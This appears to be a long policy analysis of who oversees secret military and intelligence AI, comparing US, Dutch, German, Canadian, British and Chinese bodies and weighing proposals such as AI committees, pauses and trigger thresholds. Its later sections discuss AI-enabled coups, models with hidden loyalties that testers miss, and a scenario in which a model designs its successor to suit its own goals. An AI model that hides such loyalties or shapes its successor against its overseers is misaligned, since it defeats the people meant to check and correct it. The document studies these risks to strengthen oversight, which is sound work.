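| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records across the executive branch, with less power to obtain those on foreign intelligence | Congress | Agencies can resist its requests; the president cannot dismiss its head alone |
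| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records of counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | The president, Congress and, where secrecy allows, the public | The president has removed members |

Inspectors general are best placed to collect all the records the auditor needed after the drone strike. They work inside the agency, can question its employees and don't have to wait for a committee to become interested. However, their independence depends heavily on the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Inspectors general now know that the notice rule may not protect their jobs if they open an awkward investigation.

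GAO is safer from that kind of pressure because it works for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for up to 15 years, and only Congress can start the process of removing him. GAO's survey of Pentagon AI projects showed that its auditors can find gaps in monitoring without understanding a model's inner workings.

Intelligence work is harder for GAO to audit. GAO can normally sue an agency that refuses to provide records, but not when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO's audits, so a request from the intelligence committees helps GAO gain access.

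The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has more relevant expertise on surveillance. It held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a five-seat board that needs three members for a quorum.

Even if every seat were full, the board's remit would cover only action against terrorism. The board probably could not examine the model that ranked 50,000 people by their possible links to foreign spies, unless the agency used that model to look for terrorists.

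### Insiders

An insider may notice a fault that nobody else has looked for. An engineer may know that managers ignored a bad test result, and an analyst may know that her colleagues approve whatever the model suggests. Neither can lawfully give classified details to a journalist, but employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies have a legal way to report such problems to Congress.

The route covers an "urgent concern", which includes a serious violation of law, a flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress. An analyst could use it, for example, if she learned that her managers had told the intelligence committees that a model's false alarm rate was 2 per cent when they knew it was 9 per cent in the latest test.

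1. She takes her complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, the analyst may go to the committees herself. She must first tell the agency's head, through the inspector general, and follow instructions for protecting the secrets.

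The false statement makes this a fairly clear case. If the managers had reported the 9 per cent honestly and she thought it was too high, her case would be weaker, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Her managers could argue that what counts as an acceptable error rate is a policy question.

The executive can also obstruct a complaint when the whistleblower follows every step. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found that a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not send it to the committees within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees got it in late September, after the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

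Employees of defence contractors have some legal protection if they report gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety to a member of Congress, with exceptions for intelligence work. Mayer Brown notes that Executive Order 14438 does not address these protections. As worded, the order covers congressional requests to contractors, so it should not apply to an engineer who approaches a committee on her own. She might still hesitate if her employer had just told all staff to refer any contact with Congress to its lawyers.

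Retaliation can be hard to prove. An agency may not legally suspend someone's security clearance to punish a lawful complaint, but it can claim another reason, and courts are reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. An engineer who works only on classified systems cannot do her job while she contests a suspension.

An employee can make her complaint harder to dismiss by identifying records that an inspector general can request. Saying only that the model is unsafe invites an argument about policy. If she gives the version number, the test date and the figure her managers sent to Congress that differs from the test result, the inspector general can check her claim.

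## How do other countries supervise secret military and intelligence AI?

Several democracies give outside bodies powers over their intelligence services. Canada's review agency, for example, can ask to inspect a spy agency's computer systems, and a Dutch board can block a surveillance operation before it starts. These democracies rarely give anyone outside the defence ministry similar power over the development of military AI.

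### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. If either wants to hack a computer or tap an internet cable, the responsible minister must first give permission. A three-member board, the TIB, then decides whether the permission is lawful. If the board finds it unlawful, the permission lapses and the operation cannot begin. At least two members must have long experience as judges, and the board has also had members with technical backgrounds. In an emergency, a service may start immediately, and the board checks the permission afterwards.

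The board approves operations but not the software used in them. Suppose the MIVD used the model that ranks 50,000 people by how suspicious their records look, then asked to tap the phones of ten of them. The board could ask why the service had chosen these ten and refuse the request if the answer was weak. Its decision would not determine whether the MIVD could keep using the model.

A separate review committee, the CTIVD, examines how the services use their powers. It has followed their automated data analysis since a new intelligence law took effect in 2018. It checked a sample of their analyses for *Voortgangsrapportage III*, a progress report on the law, and returned to the subject in *Rapportage IV*. CTIVD (2021) then examined tools that automatically search public and commercially available sources. It compared how the two services used these tools and checked whether that use complied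 with the law, including the requirement that data be reliable and accurate.

The committee has also reviewed the services' bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people who are not targets and never will be. It attributed some of its main findings to technical shortcomings, and many of its recommendations concerned how the services managed the data and checked who had used it. The services have since been building software that limits access to a dataset to the period covered by the permission, and they promised to expand their logs.

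In some cases the committee can give orders. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the committee's complaints division ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets they had kept too long. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 also lets the committee halt certain ongoing operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes. In return, the services need less detailed permission from the board beforehand. Bert Hubert, a software developer on the board, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan to weaken these advance checks.

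Supervision during an operation can help with AI because engineers may change a model after the board has approved an operation that relies on it. But someone on the committee has to notice the change in time.

### Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had to respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, and that its surveillance needed independent control. Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Many of the BND's surveillance measures need advance approval from the council's judicial arm, which is made up mostly of former federal judges. A second arm carries out further checks.

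The Parliamentary Oversight Panel, a group of legislators that meets in secret, supervises the federal intelligence services more generally. It can demand files, question staff and visit offices. The panel can ask whether the BND should use AI to choose targets at all, while the council rules on whether a particular measure is legal.

Neither body approves weapons. German legislators have more influence over weapons through the budget, because the Bundestag's budget committee has long had to approve defence contracts above €25 million before the ministry signs them. The committee can therefore block a large drone purchase, but software can cost less than the threshold. If the ministry bought the launcher-spotting model for €20 million and installed it on drones that the committee had approved two years earlier, the committee might never vote on the change that made the drones autonomous.

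### Canada

Canada divides the work among three bodies, including the Intelligence Commissioner and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians. The commissioner, a retired judge, must approve some ministerial authorisations for the intelligence agencies before those authorisations take effect. The committee, whose members come from both houses and hold security clearances, studies policy and spending and can examine particular activities. A minister can stop it from examining an ongoing operation, and the prime minister can order it to remove secrets from its reports.

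The third body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), has wider access. It is entitled to see everything a department holds, including classified documents and legal advice, except Cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' collective deliberations.

On 27 October 2025 Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) opened a review of AI across the government's security and intelligence work. Its chair, Marie Deschamps, a former Supreme Court judge, notified the prime minister and twelve other ministers in a letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). Reviewers will examine how departments define, use and govern AI. They may ask for documents, interviews and access to systems, and may independently inspect some of the technology, so they need not rely on what managers tell them.

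The agency wants a baseline to guide later reviews. Some of the technology is still at an early stage. For example, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned to start a pilot project in early 2026 to assess AI tools for transcription and translation, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). Reviewers who start during a pilot can suggest logs and tests before the service depends on the tools.

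No findings from the review appear to have become public by early December 2026, more than 13 months after it began. The subject is very broad for a small organisation. The letter went to the heads of the spy agencies and the armed forces, as well as those of the tax and food inspection agencies. The NSIRA Secretariat's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* provides 54 staff and about C$10.6 million for all its reviews and complaints. The agency can only make findings and recommendations, so it cannot order a department to switch off a model, though ministers may find it hard to ignore a published finding that a model does not work.

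### Britain's intelligence committee

In Britain, the most intrusive surveillance usually requires a warrant from a secretary of state, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it. If the target is a member of Parliament, the prime minister must agree too.

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies as a whole, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. It also oversees Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force, which conducts cyber operations. Parliament appoints the committee's nine members from both houses after the prime minister nominates them in consultation with the leader of the opposition.

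Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can require information on most subjects, but not on current operations. It acknowledged this limit in July 2025, adding that ministers had often agreed to let it examine current operations anyway. In March 2026, neither of the two current inquiries listed on its website was specifically about AI. One was on cloud computing and the other was on a leak of data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain.

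In 2024 the UK Parliament created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as a collection of published news articles. With a Judicial Commissioner's approval, an intelligence agency can obtain one authorisation for a whole category of similar datasets. The agency might then use them to train a language model, and the commissioner would have approved the type of data without considering the model.

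The Intelligence and Security Committee asked to receive the yearly report that lists all these datasets for ministers. The government refused and offered a separate report on new and renewed categories, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The committee pointed out that sending it a copy of the existing report would have been less work for the agencies.

The annual report also states that problems with staff, governance and remit at times left the committee unable to perform its statutory functions. In 2013 the government gave it about 15 staff and a budget of £1.84 million. For 2024–25 the government cut this to 9 staff and £1.425 million, although annual spending by the organisations the committee oversees had risen by £3 billion over a decade. The committee could not afford to bring in technical experts.

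The committee's few staff worked for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. The committee accused the Cabinet Office of interfering in its work and asked for an independent office. These complaints give only the committee's side, but the staffing figures are specific, and in May 2025 officials confirmed in writing that the committee could have 15 more posts.

Publication can also take so long that a report on an AI model could easily be out of date when it appears. The committee may publish a report only after the prime minister confirms that it contains nothing harmful to the agencies' work, or after consulting the prime minister and removing the harmful parts. It finished its report on Iran in November 2023, but officials were still completing their checks in March 2025, partly because an election had interrupted them.

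The Intelligence and Security Committee's remit also leaves out most military AI. If the Army secretly developed the launcher-hunting drone, the House of Commons Defence Committee would be responsible for overseeing it. But the Intelligence and Security Committee says ordinary select committees lack the secure computers, storage and vetted staff to handle secrets routinely. It has an interest in stressing how special its own access is. The Ministry of Defence does sometimes brief other committees privately, but a briefing given at the ministry's discretion is much weaker than a right to see the test results.

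### How Britain approves military AI

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapons. The committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The Ministry of Defence replied two months later in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

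The peers had asked the government to define autonomous weapons, as the United States does. The ministry refused, fearing that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It argued that a definition based on what a weapon could do might cover systems that never acted autonomously in practice.

The peers wanted annual figures for spending on defence AI. The ministry replied that it could not easily separate the cost of AI from the cost of the systems it is part of, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. It said it was looking for a better method. Separating the costs is difficult, but without figures Parliament cannot tell how fast the work is growing.

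Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. The peers also wanted thresholds for repeating this legal review when a weapon learns or changes. The ministry agreed that a "material" change might call for a new review but set no threshold.

The peers wrote that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". The ministry promised to share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament "via appropriate mechanisms", but did not name any. The Lords debated the report and the ministry's response on 19 April 2024, four and a half months after the report. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, was grateful for such an early debate on a fast-moving subject (Hansard, 2024).

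The ministry's main practical step came in November 2024, with the directive in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers the cyber tools and planning software that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each project must assess its ethical risks, and the result determines who approves it:

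- For a critical risk, approval comes from the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally from a minister.
- For a major risk, a central body decides, such as the committee that approves investments.
- For moderate and minor risks, the service or organisation running the project decides.

The directive bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose British officers use a model that plans network intrusions. Without safeguards, the risk of attacking a hospital might be critical. But an officer checks every plan, so the team rates the remaining risk as moderate and gets approval from its own organisation. If the officers accept nearly everything the model suggests, their checks provide little protection, yet the project has avoided senior review because of them.

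Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its staff to stop developing or using an AI system if it presents unacceptable risks, for example because it is already causing severe harm. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has no rule this direct, but the British rule lets ministry staff decide which risks are unacceptable. Every year, the board of each major defence organisation must send the second permanent secretary a statement about AI ethics, with evidence that an auditor could check. Ministers rely on the same officials for the assurances they give Parliament.

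The directive's cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the necessary tools did not yet exist. By 2025, every major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reviews these officers' work. The detailed risk assessment toolkit was not publicly available, according to the research project page *Supporting Resources*.

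Outside experts advise the UK Ministry of Defence through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which cannot refuse a project. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, and that members asked to meet more often. Alex Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told them that false output from a targeting aid does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards therefore have to let users question the system's output. The panel also discussed how to trace the way several AI systems had each influenced small decisions before a strike.

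In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The committee could bring other departments into decisions that the defence ministry now makes alone, though he did not present it as a body for supervising secret projects.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

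The European Union's AI Act requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for many risky AI systems. It does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government agency or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the MIVD lent the Dutch police its model for ranking suspected spies, and the police used it to look for drug smugglers, the Act could apply to the police's use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to European businesses keeps its duties for that commercial model even if an army buys a copy. A national overseer could start from the documents the company has to produce, but they would not describe a version that engineers later adjusted with secret data.

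National bodies supervise everything else, but few countries have one for the armed forces. The Dutch board and review committee supervise intelligence work, including the MIVD's. If the Dutch army used AI to aim its artillery, neither the Act nor those two bodies would ordinarily cover it. Supervision would depend on the defence ministry and on questions from parliament.

### China

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands them and directs the development of their weapons. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, formally approves the defence budget, but the party controls the Congress, and the published budget does not show how much goes to AI.

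The commission has its own auditors and discipline inspectors, and the party can punish senior officers severely. Li Shangfu, who had run weapons procurement, lost his post as defence minister in 2023, and the party expelled him for bribery the next year. However, the auditors and inspectors work within the party's own chain of command, and outsiders do not know whether they ever examine an AI system's error rate.

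China has published general positions on military AI, but it does not appear to have published rules that say who must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China called for human control over weapons, and in 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has joined the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, but the treaty does not oblige it to publish them. China's 2021 Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission.

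So little is public about China's internal controls that it is hard to check whether they are weak or strong. Xi could probably stop a project faster than any Western leader. But no court or legislature could make him stop one, and an engineer who knew that a favoured system did not work would take a serious risk by telling him.

### Why surveillance has judges and military AI does not

| | Approval before work starts | Access to systems | Technical staff | Power to stop |
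|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The board, for many surveillance powers | The review committee can examine the services' data and systems | The board has had technologists as members | The board can refuse permission; the committee can halt some operations |
| Germany | The control council, for much BND surveillance; the budget committee, for large arms contracts | The council and the parliamentary panel can inspect the BND | The council has its own inspectors | The council can refuse a measure; the budget committee can refuse a contract |
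| Canada | The Intelligence Commissioner, for some intelligence work | NSIRA can see everything but Cabinet confidences and may inspect technology | 54 staff for all reviews and complaints, not all of them technical | The commissioner can refuse approval; NSIRA can only recommend |
| Britain | Judges, for surveillance warrants; defence officials, for military AI | The parliamentary committee has no right to information on current operations | The committee could not afford outside experts | Judges can refuse warrants; the defence ministry must halt AI that it judges unacceptable |
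| China | Party and military leaders | No independent body is known to have access | Not public | Party and military leaders |

In all four democracies, someone outside the intelligence services can refuse permission for at least some surveillance. Only Germany's budget committee has a comparable veto over military AI, and whether that veto applies depends on the price of the contract.

Courts are a large part of the reason that surveillance is supervised more closely than military AI. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case against Britain, that an independent body must authorise bulk interception from the outset. A court ruling also led to the creation of Germany's control council. People whose messages an agency may have read can claim a right to privacy, and campaign groups can help them sue, but it is much harder to find anyone with grounds to sue over a model that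 is still in a military laboratory.

A surveillance request is also easier for a judge to assess than an AI model. The request specifies a target or purpose, a method and a period, so the judge can weigh the intrusion against the expected benefit. A general-purpose model may have no particular target when engineers start training it, and most judges know little about error rates. Defence ministries can fairly add that elected ministers are responsible for arming the troops and that outside approval takes time. These are good reasons not to require a judge's approval for every weapon, but weaker reasons to refuse outside inspection, which need not cause delay.

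The gap matters most for tools that can both spy and attack. If Canada's signals intelligence agency uses an AI model to break into a foreign ministry's network and copy its emails, the Intelligence Commissioner must approve the authorisation for that kind of work. If the agency uses the same model to wipe the ministry's servers, the law treats this as an active cyber operation, which the defence minister can authorise with the foreign minister's agreement. The commissioner has no role in that decision.

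## What oversight has been proposed for secret AI projects, and would it work?

The gaps in other countries mostly concern how officials use a finished model. The United States also has a gap at the research stage, because nobody outside the Pentagon has to approve before one of its secret laboratories lets an AI model take over designing better models. Legislators and scholars have proposed committees, reporting duties and a regulator that might close this gap. A commission that advises Congress has also called for a national project to build AGI. Most of these proposals deal with AI companies or AI in general, so it isn't obvious how each would affect a secret laboratory.

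### A laboratory that wants its model to design the next one

Suppose a Pentagon laboratory with 200 researchers is developing a model that plans cyber operations, within an existing special access programme. The model already writes much of the laboratory's code and suggests about a fifth of its experiments. The director now wants 2,000 copies of the model to choose and run most of the experiments for developing its successor, while 30 researchers check the work.

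The change might save a year, but it could pass a fault from one model to the next. If the current model sometimes misclassifies a hospital's network as military, it might skip the experiments that would have exposed the error. By then, 170 of the people who could have noticed the error would be working on something else.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). Their case depends on the claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks.

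Current rules would barely slow the director down. The 30-day wait applies to new special access programmes, but she could ask to add the work to the one she already runs. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and section 1533 exempts systems that the Pentagon uses only for research. The AI Futures Steering Committee has to write a policy for advanced models but has no power over individual projects. The deputy defence secretary could refuse the request, but only if it reached him.

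### Reporting rules modelled on covert action

Ashley Deeks, who coined the term "double black box", wants Congress to pass a framework statute that would restrict high-risk national security AI and set procedures for its use. According to Patel's summary, the statute would require the executive to report on AI much as it now reports covert action and risky cyber operations, and to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, as the War Powers Resolution requires for hostilities. It would also prohibit AI in nuclear command and control.

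If Congress modeled its rules closely on covert action law, the president would have to sign a written finding before the laboratory handed over its research. The finding would explain why the handover was necessary, and the committees would normally see it before the handover took place.

Patel doubts that AI produces distinct events to report. This matters less here than on a battlefield, because the director is asking for a particular change on a particular day, and Congress could name that change in the statute. It is harder to answer her questions about whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the information, and whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand it. Congress would have little reason to copy the exception that allows late notice of a covert action, since a research plan is rarely an emergency.

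Deeks also suggests an expert board, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel thinks independent experts with access to secrets are critical, but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and far more resources. Its members would also need protection from dismissal by the president. Congress could put the experts in the legislative branch instead, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, though agencies would probably resist giving them access more strongly.

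Patel would also strengthen oversight offices inside agencies. Chief AI officers are supposed to both promote AI and make sure it is safe, and she suggests separating the two jobs. Congress could set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices and let their staff report directly to its committees. Patel acknowledges that an official responsible only for safety might be left out of the work that needs checking.

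All of this relies on officials willing to report bad news. At a panel on Deeks's book, the law professor Martin Lederman argued that the Trump administration had made intelligence officials choose between giving the president what he wants and losing their jobs, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Another panellist, Alan Rozenshtein, warned that AI could let the executive act much faster than Congress or the courts can react. Deeks said she had become more pessimistic about technology companies as an outside check.

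### Putting the committees' knowledge together

Because congressional committees hold related secrets separately, Hathaway and colleagues propose a Congressional National Security Council, their most ambitious remedy. The leaders of the armed services, intelligence and foreign affairs committees would regularly brief one another there, and staff would have their own working group. The council could not write laws or take work away from any committee, and Congress could create it without the president's support.

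In the laboratory's case, the armed services leaders might know about the 2,000 copies, while the intelligence leaders might know that foreign spies had broken into a company that supplies the laboratory's software. Either fact might seem manageable alone, but together they would be a strong reason to delay, because a spy who altered the current model might also influence its successor.

Hathaway and colleagues also propose that each of the three kinds of committee include at least two members from each of the other two, one from each party. Committee leaders would sit on the other committees without a vote. But shared members help little if they can't tell one committee what they learned on another. Senator Tim Kaine sat on both the armed services and foreign relations committees during the crisis over the US strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. He could not tell his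 foreign relations colleagues relevant facts about cyber operations that he had learned from the armed services committee. The researchers would let a member share a secret when a reasonable person would consider doing so necessary for lawmaking.

Joint briefings need less change. A former staff member told the researchers that briefings after the raid on Osama bin Laden let Congress follow the operation from the intelligence to the targeting to the raid. Agencies also had to settle their disagreements beforehand and could not tell each friendly committee what it wanted to hear. But agencies that prepare together can also agree on what to leave out.

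A congressional staff member who thought working groups were possible also called them "a time sink" and said committees would need money for more staff. Hathaway and colleagues accept this and concede that their proposals would not give members technical expertise or force the executive to be candid. If no committee knew about the laboratory's request, committee leaders would have nothing to share.

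### Should Congress create a committee for AI?

Several Democrats want a committee that specialises in AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for one on 9 September 2026, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján wants a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject. His would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the Senate's work on AI. He said it would "complement, not displace" existing committees, but he didn't specify its members or exact powers.

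In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI to both candidates for Senate majority leader. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, supported the idea, saying "I do think we need a joint committee," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint select committee because of the danger from automated AI research. Deeks wants a joint committee too.

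NEPM's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December to lead their 56-seat majority. Schumer's spokeswoman had said that he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, who have the most to lose from a new committee. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on how to address catastrophic risks.

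Hathaway and colleagues would expect this resistance. They report that Senator John McCain tried to create a select committee on cybersecurity in 2011 but failed because almost every committee leader refused to give up jurisdiction. They add that members now shape most legislation in committee rather than on the floor, so members lose influence over a subject when their committee loses jurisdiction over it.

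Luján's proposal would take nothing away from the existing committees, which makes it easier to pass but also makes the new committee weaker. Without the legal powers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a coordinating committee might hold useful hearings on AI but never learn that a secret AI laboratory existed.

What the committee could do also depends on how Congress creates it:

- The House can set up a select committee by simple majority. Such decisions will appear in the rules package it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*. House Democrats were already considering an AI committee in September, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported.
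- The Senate can create one by resolution, but opponents can usually block a resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans.
- Both houses can create a joint committee without the president. A legal duty for the Pentagon to inform that committee would require a statute, which the president could veto.

A new committee would also have to decide how much to do in public. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the nine private forums on AI that Schumer organised in 2023. They say technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, while the press and public could not check the executives' claims. The committee could question the laboratory's director about secret test results only in private, but it could debate in public whether any laboratory should need permission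 to automate its research.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission with public and private members to work out what role the government should play. Her precedents include the commission on the September 11 attacks, which took about 20 months from its creation to its final report. The laboratory might finish its successor long before a new commission reported, but Baird also wants some steps taken immediately, including a requirement for embedded independent reviewers.

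### Monitoring, licensing and pauses

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the bill closest to the laboratory's case. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. This would help overseers know what is technically possible. If commercial models could already run month-long research projects, for example, a committee would have reason to ask whether the Pentagon's could too. But tracking doesn't give anyone the power to stop a project, and a civilian centre would need access to secret laboratories before it could include their work.

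The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, which in the House bill generally means one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

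An inspector could estimate when the laboratory crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by knowing only the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If the laboratory had 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A training run would then reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A new training method could produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, though the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

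Critics say that slowing American development could help competitors, and the people running a secret military project would make that argument especially forcefully. Supporters reply that the purpose of the pause is to wait until the government can manage the risks. The bill would affect the laboratory only if it bound the government's own projects as well as companies. Trump has rejected mandatory licensing of new models, so he would almost certainly veto the bill.

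### One national project to build AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race for AGI. The executive would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The recommendation included no approval gates.

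Multiyear contracts would make the work faster and more predictable. They would also weaken Congress's best tool, because the government might already have promised the money for the next three years when a committee objected to the laboratory's plan.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and co-authors considered whether to merge the leading efforts. A single project would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety, but it could also alarm China and intensify the race between countries. The government might protect one project's models better than several companies could, though one project would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar's team worried most about the concentration of power and tentatively concluded that centralising would do more harm than good.

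Supporters of a single project can fairly answer that it would be easier to supervise, because Congress would know which director to question, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission. But overseers would have less to compare the project with. Today, if a laboratory's director says nobody can test for a certain fault, a committee can ask a rival company whether that is true. Independent experts would be much harder to find if everyone qualified worked for the project.

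In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race usually assume, then a rival that feared losing might attack first. Katzke and Futerman add that the winner might lose control of its system or use it to undermine democracy at home. They conclude that two rival countries would be better off holding back, provided each could trust the other to do the same.

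Their argument is weakest on trust, because a secret laboratory is exactly what the other country would worry about. Verification might help, and the 23 recommendations from the Institute for Progress, which published Fist and colleagues' work, include using the United States' AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability. But a country would have trouble reassuring others about its secret laboratories if it could not find out what those laboratories were doing.

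### Safeguards against a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger to democracy more closely. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials. The paper describes three sources of danger: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group with sole access to powerful AI abilities such as planning cyberattacks.

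Granting the laboratory's request could create all three. A director or an intruder who gave the current model a secret loyalty could have it build the same loyalty into its successor. With only 30 researchers left, fewer people would be able to notice or refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors say developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, and should let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. They also say several independent groups should have access to the most powerful AI capabilities, and no single person should control enough military AI to take power. They advise against a centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and say any such project needs special protection against a coup.

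Giving more people access to a model that can plan cyberattacks makes it easier to steal or misuse. The laboratory could limit that risk by keeping the model's files on its own computers and letting cleared congressional staff question the model there. Audits are less certain to work, because no test reliably distinguishes a model with no secret loyalty from one whose loyalty is well hidden.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a committee facing a similar choice. A model has taken over much of a fictional company's research, and employees find signs that it is designing a successor to suit its own goals. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. The committee votes six to four to continue in one ending and six to four to slow down in the other. The scenario illustrates the danger of asking for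 permission late, when the company already depends on the model, though it is not evidence about how real committees behave.

### When should a project need new approval?

Under staged escalation, officials would make the decision earlier, but they would need triggers to know when a project has reached the next stage. The thresholds below are hypothetical ones for the laboratory.

| Trigger | Possible threshold | What it could miss |
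|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The model completes half of a set of week-long research tasks without help | An ability nobody tested |
| Autonomy | The model chooses more than 30 per cent of experiments | Researchers who formally choose but accept every suggestion |
| Access | The model can change its own training code, reach an outside network or control a weapon | A person or another program that carries out its instructions |
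| Number of copies | More than 500 copies run at once | A few much faster copies that do the same amount of work |

The project should need approval when it meets any one of these thresholds, because each covers risks the others miss. For example, a model that scores badly on research tasks could still do harm if it controlled a weapon, and two thousand copies of a mediocre model could make changes faster than anyone could check them.

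Measurement often comes too late. If outside testers need eight weeks and the laboratory retrains its model every four, the results describe a model two versions old. Most existing reviews also happen near or after release. But a model that designs its successor could do damage before anyone outside the laboratory uses it, so the triggers have to apply to work inside the laboratory. Testing may also get harder. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

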